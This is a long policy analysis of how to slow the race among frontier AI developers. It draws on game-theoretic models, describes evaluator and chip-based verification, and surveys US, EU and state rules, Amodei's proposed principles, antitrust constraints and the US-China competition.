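Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and some of the company's conditional promises to delay apply only above it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. An outside measurement can therefore help show whether a pledge applies, as well as whether the developer is keeping it.

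METR's estimate ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If an agreement had required Anthropic to slow down by a quarter, an estimate this rough could hardly have shown whether it had. METR might do better if it had longer access, or if the agreement covered something easier to count than progress.

Readers also have to take much of the report on trust, because it is heavily redacted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasoning is plausible, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell how much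 each reason influenced the decision.

### Whom the evaluators answer to

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, sets out conditions for evaluators to be independent. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluators should control their own reports and disclose what access they had. Each company should also admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

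METR meets much of this standard. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its research. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI is providing computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work, but he also cites a report by The Information that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion.

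Even an organisation that takes no money from the company depends on it for access. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee in advance, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. An evaluator that hopes for a longer contract or better access later has some reason to be lenient.

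Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a regulator chooses those inspectors and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide how long they stay. A company that intended to break a pledge could end its evaluators' access first. Rivals could take that as a warning only if they had agreed beforehand to treat it as one.

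Most of the evaluators' reports go to the public in edited form. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear Transluce's complaints about access. This helps if OpenAI's management is hiding something from the board, but it doesn't help rivals, because the committee has no duty to tell them that OpenAI has broken its word.

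Publication also takes time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but for a broken promise it adds to the delay L. At δ = 0.9, an evaluator that needs five months to find and confirm a breach would still deter it, but not if publication took another two months. An agreement on speed would probably need a separate, faster channel for reporting breaches.

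### Evidence from computer chips

Chips could provide evidence that depends less on a company's cooperation. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which draw a great deal of power. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out how inspectors could use them:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
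2. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the fingerprints.
3. The developer hands over a record of the training run that produced them, with its data, code and intermediate versions.
4. The inspectors repeat short pieces of the run and check that the results match.

A developer that hid a training run would have fingerprints on its chips that it could not explain, and inspectors would not have to examine many chips to find them. In the earlier example, one of Gan's developers secretly raised its research share from 0.06 to 5 percent. If the extra research occupied about 5 percent of its chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips, however many the developer had in total. If a secret project used only 1 percent of the chips, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have the same chance of finding it.

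*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features in the chips themselves, and two use separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Anyone breaking the rules would have to defeat every method in use to go undetected. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 87.5 percent.

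Much of this technology isn't ready. Baker and his co-authors found that many of the devices still had to be built or tested against determined attackers. Governments would also need people who can operate them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in verification and compliance than in institutions and organisation.

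Better devices would still leave some gaps. Random samples cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors also have to recognise capability research, and much of reinforcement learning looks a lot like serving customers because it consists of a model producing answers. A promise to keep the research share low is therefore harder to check from chips alone than a promise not to start a very large training run. Neither kind of check would reveal better algorithms.

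For pledges between companies in the same country, chip records and embedded evaluators would work best together. The evaluators could say what a job was for, and the chip records could show whether the company had told them about every job.

### When openness makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk, which suggests that inspections might do harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) examines when this is true. In its model, two developers again trade safety for performance, but the better performer doesn't always win. How often it wins depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, m.

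In a standard formula of this type, a developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1m)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. The probability is 52 percent at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and almost 100 percent at m = 100. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When m is low, cutting corners barely improves a developer's chances, so a less decisive race is usually safer.

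Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Developers that learn they are far apart compete less, since the outcome is fairly clear, while those that learn they are close cut back on safety, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. Emery and his co-authors find that the second effect makes public information more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In moderately decisive races, public information is often safer, because everyone except the closely matched developers takes more care. With private information, developers don't know where they stand and continue to take risks.

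They also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, whereas in the older model only the winner's does. The more it adds, the more dangerous the race becomes, because the loser is usually a weaker developer that cut more corners, and because each developer has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions.

The leading American companies are close together, so news about capabilities could intensify the race between them. If one is reported to have doubled its pace, its rivals learn that they may soon be behind. Whether they would respond by cutting corners depends on how much they would lose by coming second, and people disagree about that. In an ordinary market, customers may stay with a slightly worse product. But if the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement gains a permanent lead, being a few weeks ahead could decide the race.

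Fudenberg and Koh's work is more favourable to openness, because it finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A long delay in detecting a broken pledge has the same effect in the repeated game. In the model by Emery and his co-authors, developers choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival. News that a rival is close is therefore probably more dangerous when developers haven't made a pledge. Once they have, the same news can reassure each of them that the other isn't pulling ahead.

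But rivals don't necessarily need to see each other's capabilities to know whether the others are complying. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by developers. The proposal is meant for safety claims, but the method would also suit a pledge on speed. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had put less than 10 percent of its computing power into capability research that month, without revealing how good its models were. In Table B, this would raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is being careful, without showing how close the race was.

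This works better for some promises than for others. If a developer has promised to pause once its model can replace its research staff, confirming that it has paused also reveals that it has such a model. A limit on computing power reveals much less, but a developer can get around it with better algorithms. To detect such improvements, an evaluator has to test what the models can do. The evaluator could keep the models' actual level secret by reporting only whether they had improved faster than the agreed rate, but it would need a more exact measure of progress than METR had in November.

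## Rules that bind every developer

An evaluator can check a developer's speed only against an agreed limit. A law could set that limit for every company in a country, so no company would have to fear being the only one to respect it. But most rules for the AI industry regulate something other than speed.

| What the rule acts on | Example | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing a safety framework, reporting accidents | Anything, as long as they report it |
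| Safety effort | Audits, or a minimum amount of safety research | Develop new models as fast as they like |
| Release | Official approval before a model goes on sale | Train stronger models and use them internally |
| Speed | A cap on capability research, or a wait between models | Compete on products, prices and safety |

A rule on release can slow development indirectly, because a company gains less from finishing a model early if it can't sell it. But in Gan's main case, half of the danger at full speed comes from training stronger models, which a rule that covers only release doesn't directly restrict.

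### More safety research without a speed limit

Gan also calculated the effect of a rule that changes only safety effort. He raised the share of computing power that all three developers spend on safety research and let them choose their own research share as before.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under the best common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
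| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

By Gan's formulas, a safety share of 25 percent would have lowered the probability of catastrophe to about 46 percent if the developers had kept their research share at 50 percent. But with the extra safety knowledge, each month of delay removes less danger, so a racing developer no longer finds the delay worthwhile. Each developer speeds up, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 16, and the developers lose roughly a quarter of the safety they had gained.

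A research share of 75 percent is also the most the model allows, because safety research takes the other 25 percent and leaves nothing for customers. No real company could run like that for long. The developers in Gan's model can because the model leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff, so real developers would probably speed up less.

The gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent also overstates the advantage of a speed limit that a government might adopt. The best common limit nearly stops capability research for years. With the original safety share of 5 percent and a limit that delays arrival by no more than 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, only somewhat lower than with the larger safety share alone. Most of that gap therefore comes from how long the developers wait.

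### The rules in December 2026

The rule that covers the most leading American companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
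2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness. The Accord has no penalties, and the signatories wrote only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

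Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in his model, because a month's head start would be worth as much to each developer as before. The audits could lower the risk by getting developers to do more for safety, but the developers would then speed up, as in the table above. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. However, his model can't show how well the audits would work, and it leaves out an effect they might have. In an assurance game such as Table B, a developer has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rivals' audits. Developers would need to see each other's audit results for this to happen, but the Accord doesn't require them to publish the results.

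The laws in force have penalties, but they too mainly cover disclosure, safety effort and release. Several American states, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI, and California's was the first to take effect.

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Four layers of controls and audits | None | September 2026 |
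| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers offering such models in the EU, in principle those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models against theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
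| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. It can examine a model and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that expects this has reason to do its safety work before release, but it can keep training its next model in the meantime.

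Fines of this size also couldn't enforce a speed limit. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has an annual turnover of $50 billion. In Gan's main case, a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of a developer's expected value, which would be $25 billion here. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, and California's would be negligible. These amounts may be enough to make a company publish a document or report an accident, because it loses little by doing so. They wouldn't deter a company that could gain a month by breaking a rule.

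### Amodei's principles for a law

The essay in which Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November is mainly a proposal for legislation. It would apply only to companies at the frontier, and Diario TI summarises its five principles:

| Principle | What it would require | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents | Disclosure and safety effort |
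| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use | Release, and speed when they block training |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders employee-like access | Disclosure |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model may not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work | Speed |
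| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Speed |

Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and let states demand more. He also thinks companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone isn't enough. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would ignore most of the danger when deciding how fast to develop AI.

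#### What the waiting period would do

The waiting period is the essay's most concrete limit on speed. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, that a new model arrives every seven weeks and each makes research 10 percent faster. Researchers would then be using a model that was on average 1.2 generations old after a 60-day wait and 1.8 generations old after a 90-day wait, which would make their research roughly 11 to 16 percent slower than without the wait. If each new model made research 30 percent faster, the wait would make research about 27 to 38 percent slower. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as self-improvement increases. A qualified agency could also extend the wait.

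Because every developer would have to wait, none would fall behind by waiting. But a month's head start would be as valuable as before, so developers would still have as much reason to hurry through the work they were allowed to do.

The effect of a mandatory wait would depend heavily on the law's wording. If the wait applied only to models much more capable than their predecessors, a company could avoid it by releasing its progress in small steps. A wait triggered by a large improvement over the developer's own last model would slow every developer. If the law compared each model with the best in the industry instead, only the leader would have to wait, and a rival a few months behind could use the time to catch up. Being first would then be worth less, which would weaken the incentive to race, but the leader would be unlikely to support such a law.

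#### Holding capability to the level of safety

The fifth principle is close to a rule of advancing capability no faster than safety, which Fudenberg and Koh's two firms would sometimes like to follow but can't always sustain by themselves. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because companies could get around a cap with better algorithms. But thresholds require a regulator to measure capability and safety, and the essay gives no threshold values, leaving those to a qualified agency.

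Under OpenAI's proposal of the same day, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and they would compare models by *perplexity* and other tests, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Amodei called this a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text and divides it in the same way. But it mainly reflects the first stage of training, and could miss much of what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. Unlike Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's relies on standards that companies agree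 among themselves and gives government no specific role.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set up rules and a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

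Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Unlike a speed limit, the ban would also make it illegal to reach the end point of Gan's takeoff, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If developers believed the ban would last, they would have no reason to race to that point. They would still compete to sell the best model the law allowed, so they would keep developing models up to the legal limit.

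That line is unclear. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might include models already on sale. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger but harder to test for.

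The temporary pause might last long enough to lower the risk substantially. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause by every developer at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project. By the same formula, a complete stop of 60 to 90 days would lower it only to between 66 and 69 percent. A department that took a year to write its rules could therefore lower the risk more than a single waiting period would. These figures assume that the pause comes at the start of the takeoff and that developers then resume at their previous speed.

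Even the threat of dissolution would need inspectors to detect cheating. In the earlier example of a broken promise, cheating raised a developer's expected payoff by about 70 percent. A developer that would lose everything if caught would still gain on average by cheating unless the chance of being caught was above 41 percent. Prison sentences for the executives who decided to cheat would lower that threshold, because they would risk more than losing their company.

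Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but the Los Angeles Times gave it little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Any bill would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

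### Disputes over binding rules

#### Who writes the rules

Companies that ask for regulation may hope to shape it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in response to Amodei that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers this, since a start-up wouldn't face the rules until it reached the frontier, by which time it would probably have lawyers too.

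Keeping new developers out might even slow the race. In Gan's main case, the risk is 53 percent with two developers and 75 percent with three, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. The drawbacks would be higher prices and more power for the few companies that remained. Both are serious objections to such a rule, but neither is a reason to think it wouldn't work.

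A greater worry for safety is that the incumbents would write weak rules. Common Dreams quotes Bullock's complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay contradicts it on both points. Bullock suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

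#### A regulator that makes mistakes

Le Pogam also called the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will turn out to be. They argue that judging models one at a time is therefore bound to fail and could give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on.

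Leaving the decision to the companies has its own weakness, which philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose three developers each have a model of a dangerous kind, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 27 percent. The results change if a regulator also has to approve:

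| | Chance that a dangerous model comes out |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | 27% |
| Developers decide, and a regulator that misses 1 danger in 10 must agree | 3% |
| Developers decide, and a regulator that misses 5 in 10 must agree | 14% |
| A regulator that misses 5 in 10 decides, and developers stop checking | 50% |

These figures assume that everyone's mistakes are independent and that the regulator makes one decision for all three models. Even a poor regulator helps as long as the companies stay as careful as before. The last row shows the case Westover and Sheffield warn about, where the companies treat approval as proof of safety. If the companies and the regulator use the same flawed tests, their mistakes will coincide, and the regulator will catch much less.

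Le Pogam's concern applies more when a regulator wrongly judges a safe model to be dangerous, because that mistake keeps all three versions off the market. If three developers decided for themselves, all three versions would be kept off only if every developer made the mistake, which would happen once in a thousand cases.

#### Benefits that arrive later

A limit that works will also delay any benefits from the next models. Amodei gives medicine and poverty reduction as examples, and AI's benefits are one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause. Gan's common rule leaves out this loss, but his figures show how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of delay. In the main case, a month's delay at racing speed removes 8.25 percent of hazard, and discounting offsets 0.25 percentage points of that. Waiting a month is therefore worthwhile unless the public loses more than 8 percent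 of everything at stake by doing so.

If delay caused the public a loss of 1 percent a month, the hurdle under a common rule would rise from 0.25 to 1.25 percent. By Gan's figures, the best research share would then be between 0.33 and 3.1 percent, which is more than the 0.06 percent of his common rule but still far below 50 percent. The case for a limit is weaker if the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, a month's delay removes only about 1.7 percent of hazard, so a public loss of 1.5 percent a month would justify racing. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure common diseases might well put the loss that high.

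Customers would wait longer for better models but would get more use of existing ones in the meantime. When a developer cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 50 to 7.7 percent, the share that serves customers rises from 45 to about 87 percent.

Other models show more directly how a rule can be too strict. In the race from *To regulate or not*, players who skip precautions and move 1.5 times as fast earn 1.2 each when the accident probability is 20 percent, while safe players earn 1. Compulsory safety would lower each player's earnings by 0.2. When the accident probability is 60 percent, two unsafe players earn 0.6 each, and the same rule would raise each player's earnings by 0.4. A regulator that can't tell which race it faces should impose the rule if it thinks the chance of the more dangerous one is at least one in three. That threshold counts only the players'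 earnings, and it would be lower if an accident also harmed the public.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also earn more by racing while the hazard is low, so a limit that took effect too early would reduce their earnings for little benefit. A rule tied to capability thresholds partly avoids this problem because, if the thresholds are roughly right, it restricts nobody until models become dangerous.

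#### Limits too weak to matter

Critics on the other side think Amodei's proposal would change the race little. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety organisation CivAI, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The rough calculation above supports him on this point. If AI systems had doubled the speed of research, a wait that slowed it by 11 to 16 percent would leave research at about 1.7 or 1.8 times its original speed.

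The fifth principle could be much stricter, because a regulator could refuse to let anyone pass a threshold until safety had caught up, however long that took. But a law with lenient thresholds could satisfy all five principles without slowing anyone. Sanders and Casar's bill leaves less to the regulator's discretion, but is less likely to pass. A weak law might still be useful if it created the agency, the tests and the access for evaluators that a stricter law would need later. It could also lead lawmakers to think they had dealt with the problem.

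### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that don't want to wait for Congress could try to agree on a limit among themselves, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight, in an analysis of agreements on pacing, explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways:

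- Some kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. Price fixing is one example, and an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is another.
- For the rest, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement among companies to slow down could count as restricting output, because it would delay better models. Good intentions would not necessarily be a defense. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

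Gan's model shows why judges might be suspicious of such an agreement. His best common rule is the research share that gives the three developers the highest joint payoff. A cartel would choose the same share, because the calculation ignores what customers lose. The reduction in risk may well justify that loss, but a court would have to decide whether the danger was real or just an excuse, and it would hear about the danger mostly from the companies that wanted the agreement.

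#### Ways round the problem

The safest course is for the government to set the limit. Companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation together. Amodei asked for government support for this reason in his September essay, and mentioned mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Mediation alone would offer less protection, because customers and other private parties can also sue under antitrust law, and an official's approval doesn't necessarily prevent those lawsuits.

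Congress could instead pass an exemption for agreements on safety. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to organisations that develop standards. This would give some protection to companies that did safety research together, but it wouldn't cover a plain agreement to slow down, which is neither a joint venture nor a standards organisation. Gan thinks his results support treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but he says they don't prove an exemption would be harmless. A narrow exemption could cover only the speed of capability research, require the companies to publish the agreement, and expire unless Congress renewed it. These conditions would make it harder for the companies to use their meetings to fix prices.

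Standards bodies carry less legal risk and could start sooner. Competitors could agree on how to measure capability and what safety evidence to collect, while each decided for itself when to train and release models. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction between agreeing to slow down and investing jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines". But a law firm that Gan cites says that even the meetings on standards under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

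A standard leaves every company free to hurry, which is both its legal advantage and its weakness. It would help most in Table B, where developers would have better grounds to trust each other if they could measure each other's care in the same way. In Table A, they would need a rule with a penalty, but antitrust law is meant to prevent private agreements to punish a company for moving too fast.

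### A cautious public developer

A government could also enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer improves welfare in some circumstances, but the competition it adds can cancel out the caution it encourages in private firms.

The two effects cancel out almost exactly in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where nobody knows anyone's capability (μ = 1 and e = 1). Two private teams have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a completely safe public team joins them, the private teams lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent. The public team is no more capable than the others and takes every precaution, so it wins less than 4 percent of the time. If the government instead took over one of the two private teams and made it completely safe, the risk would fall to 12 percent,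 as in the earlier example with two teams.

A public project would do better if it had more resources than its competitors, because it could then be careful and still have a good chance of winning. It would also do better if private developers didn't mind losing to it. At e = 1, they consider a public victory as bad as a disaster, so they gain nothing from the public team's care. A government could make losing more acceptable to them by promising in advance to license the technology to every company on equal terms.

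## Rivals beyond the reach of a national rule

Neither a cautious American project nor an American law would have any authority over developers in China. A national limit on the pace of AI development would apply to every company in the United States, but the country as a whole would be restraining itself unilaterally.

If Congress passed a strict version of Amodei's five principles, American developers would slow down together, so none would lose ground to another, but all would lose ground to Chinese developers. If the danger depends mostly on the leading developer, the world would be no safer once a Chinese company took the lead, and it would be less safe if that company took fewer precautions. If the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement gains a permanent lead, repealing the law would come too late. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason,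 writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wrote in the same essay that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. This is an executive's estimate, not a test result, and "rarely" makes it closer to a ceiling than an average. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, also thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Comparing released models can misstate the gap because companies hold some models back. While Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026, for example, such a comparison would have understated its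 lead.

Suppose American developers lead by L months of progress at their present pace. A new law slows them to a fraction f of that pace, while Chinese developers move at a fraction s of it. The gap shrinks by s − f months of progress each month, so Chinese developers catch up after L/(s − f) months.

| American pace under the law | 6-month lead, China at full pace | 12-month lead, China at full pace | 6-month lead, China at 80% |
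|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months | 10 years |
| 84% | 38 months | 75 months | Never |

The last row corresponds to the earlier estimate for a 90-day wait when each new model speeds up research by 10 percent. That wait would use up the lead slowly, whereas a complete stop would do so within a year.

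If Chinese developers keep their full pace, a slowdown can delay American developers by only as many months as their lead before China catches up, however they spread it out. If the Americans work at half pace, for example, a six-month lead lasts a year, and they end that year six months behind where they would otherwise have been. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but by his own estimate of the lead, Chinese developers would probably catch up before the slowdown had added one year.

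The same problem affects Gan's common rule with a delay of up to 12 months. A Chinese developer that had been six to twelve months behind would finish level with the Americans or up to six months ahead of them. Gan's model has no such developer, so the 47 percent risk he calculated under that rule would not apply.

However, a follower's pace may depend on the leader's. Chinese developers can learn from American models through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers, and a slower leader gives them less to copy. If, for illustration, 40 percent of China's progress came from following the Americans, halving the American pace would reduce the Chinese pace to 80 percent. A six-month lead would then last 20 months, instead of the 12 it would last if China kept its full pace. A chip shortage that slowed Chinese developers by the same amount would have the same effect.

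### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham and colleagues' model, published by the research organisation RAND, shows the objection in its purest form. The two countries choose their pace without knowing each other's choice. With the earlier numbers (a prize gap of 10, a 30 percent chance for the slower country and a shared cost of 1) and nothing for arriving second, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

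| | China at normal pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US at normal pace** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **US accelerates** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If both countries are racing and the United States slows down alone, its payoff drops from 4 to 2. It gets no safer, because the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole shared cost. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change. If a second racer added danger of its own, slowing down alone would raise the American payoff once American racing added more than 2 to the shared cost.

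The model also assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and the other only gets to use it. If the second country built its own six months later, coming second would probably be less bad, unless the winner used those six months to shut it out. With a prize gap of 4 instead of 10, a country that accelerated alone would gain 0.8, but both countries would lose 1, so the game would become an assurance game like Table B.

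RAND's two countries also start level. A real country that is well ahead could choose the normal pace and still be the favourite, so it would lose less by holding back than a country in the table does. The two countries also agree about the size of the prize and the danger, which real governments may not.

#### When the countries choose repeatedly

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, which it does with the same probability each time. Until then, they earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose each promises to keep the normal pace, backed by the threat of a permanent return to racing. If the ordinary returns are the same at either pace, RAND's equations reduce to a simple condition. The promise holds if

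c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B)

where a is the probability that AGI arrives in a given round. The other letters have the same meaning as before: c is the shared cost, x the slower country's chance of winning, and A − B the prize gap.

The repeated game differs from the one-off game only by the factor a. A country that breaks the promise has better odds only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but it brings on the shared cost whenever AGI arrives. With the numbers in the table, restraint fails in the one-off game because 1 is less than 2, but it holds in the repeated game as long as a is below 50 percent.

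A round is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month, the promise holds when that takes six months but not when it takes seven. Restraint is also easier to sustain if both countries earn more by being careful before AGI arrives, and harder if a country that accelerates alone gets much better products in that time. Abraham and colleagues conclude that Washington and Beijing would need a shared view of the danger and a way to verify each other's conduct.

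### What Amodei and the two governments want

Amodei wants to use part of the American lead for safety while making it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports to slow China: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

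He would also negotiate with China at four levels of ambition. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the lowest as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest as a full pause. The order makes sense for rivals that don't trust each other. A country gives up almost nothing in the race by banning AI help with bioweapons, but it could lose if it kept to a speed limit that the other side secretly broke.

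President Trump refused to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Alberto. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he admitted that AI had some bad elements but opposed any "globalist" regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, the prize gap and the temptation to race are as large as they can be in RAND's model.

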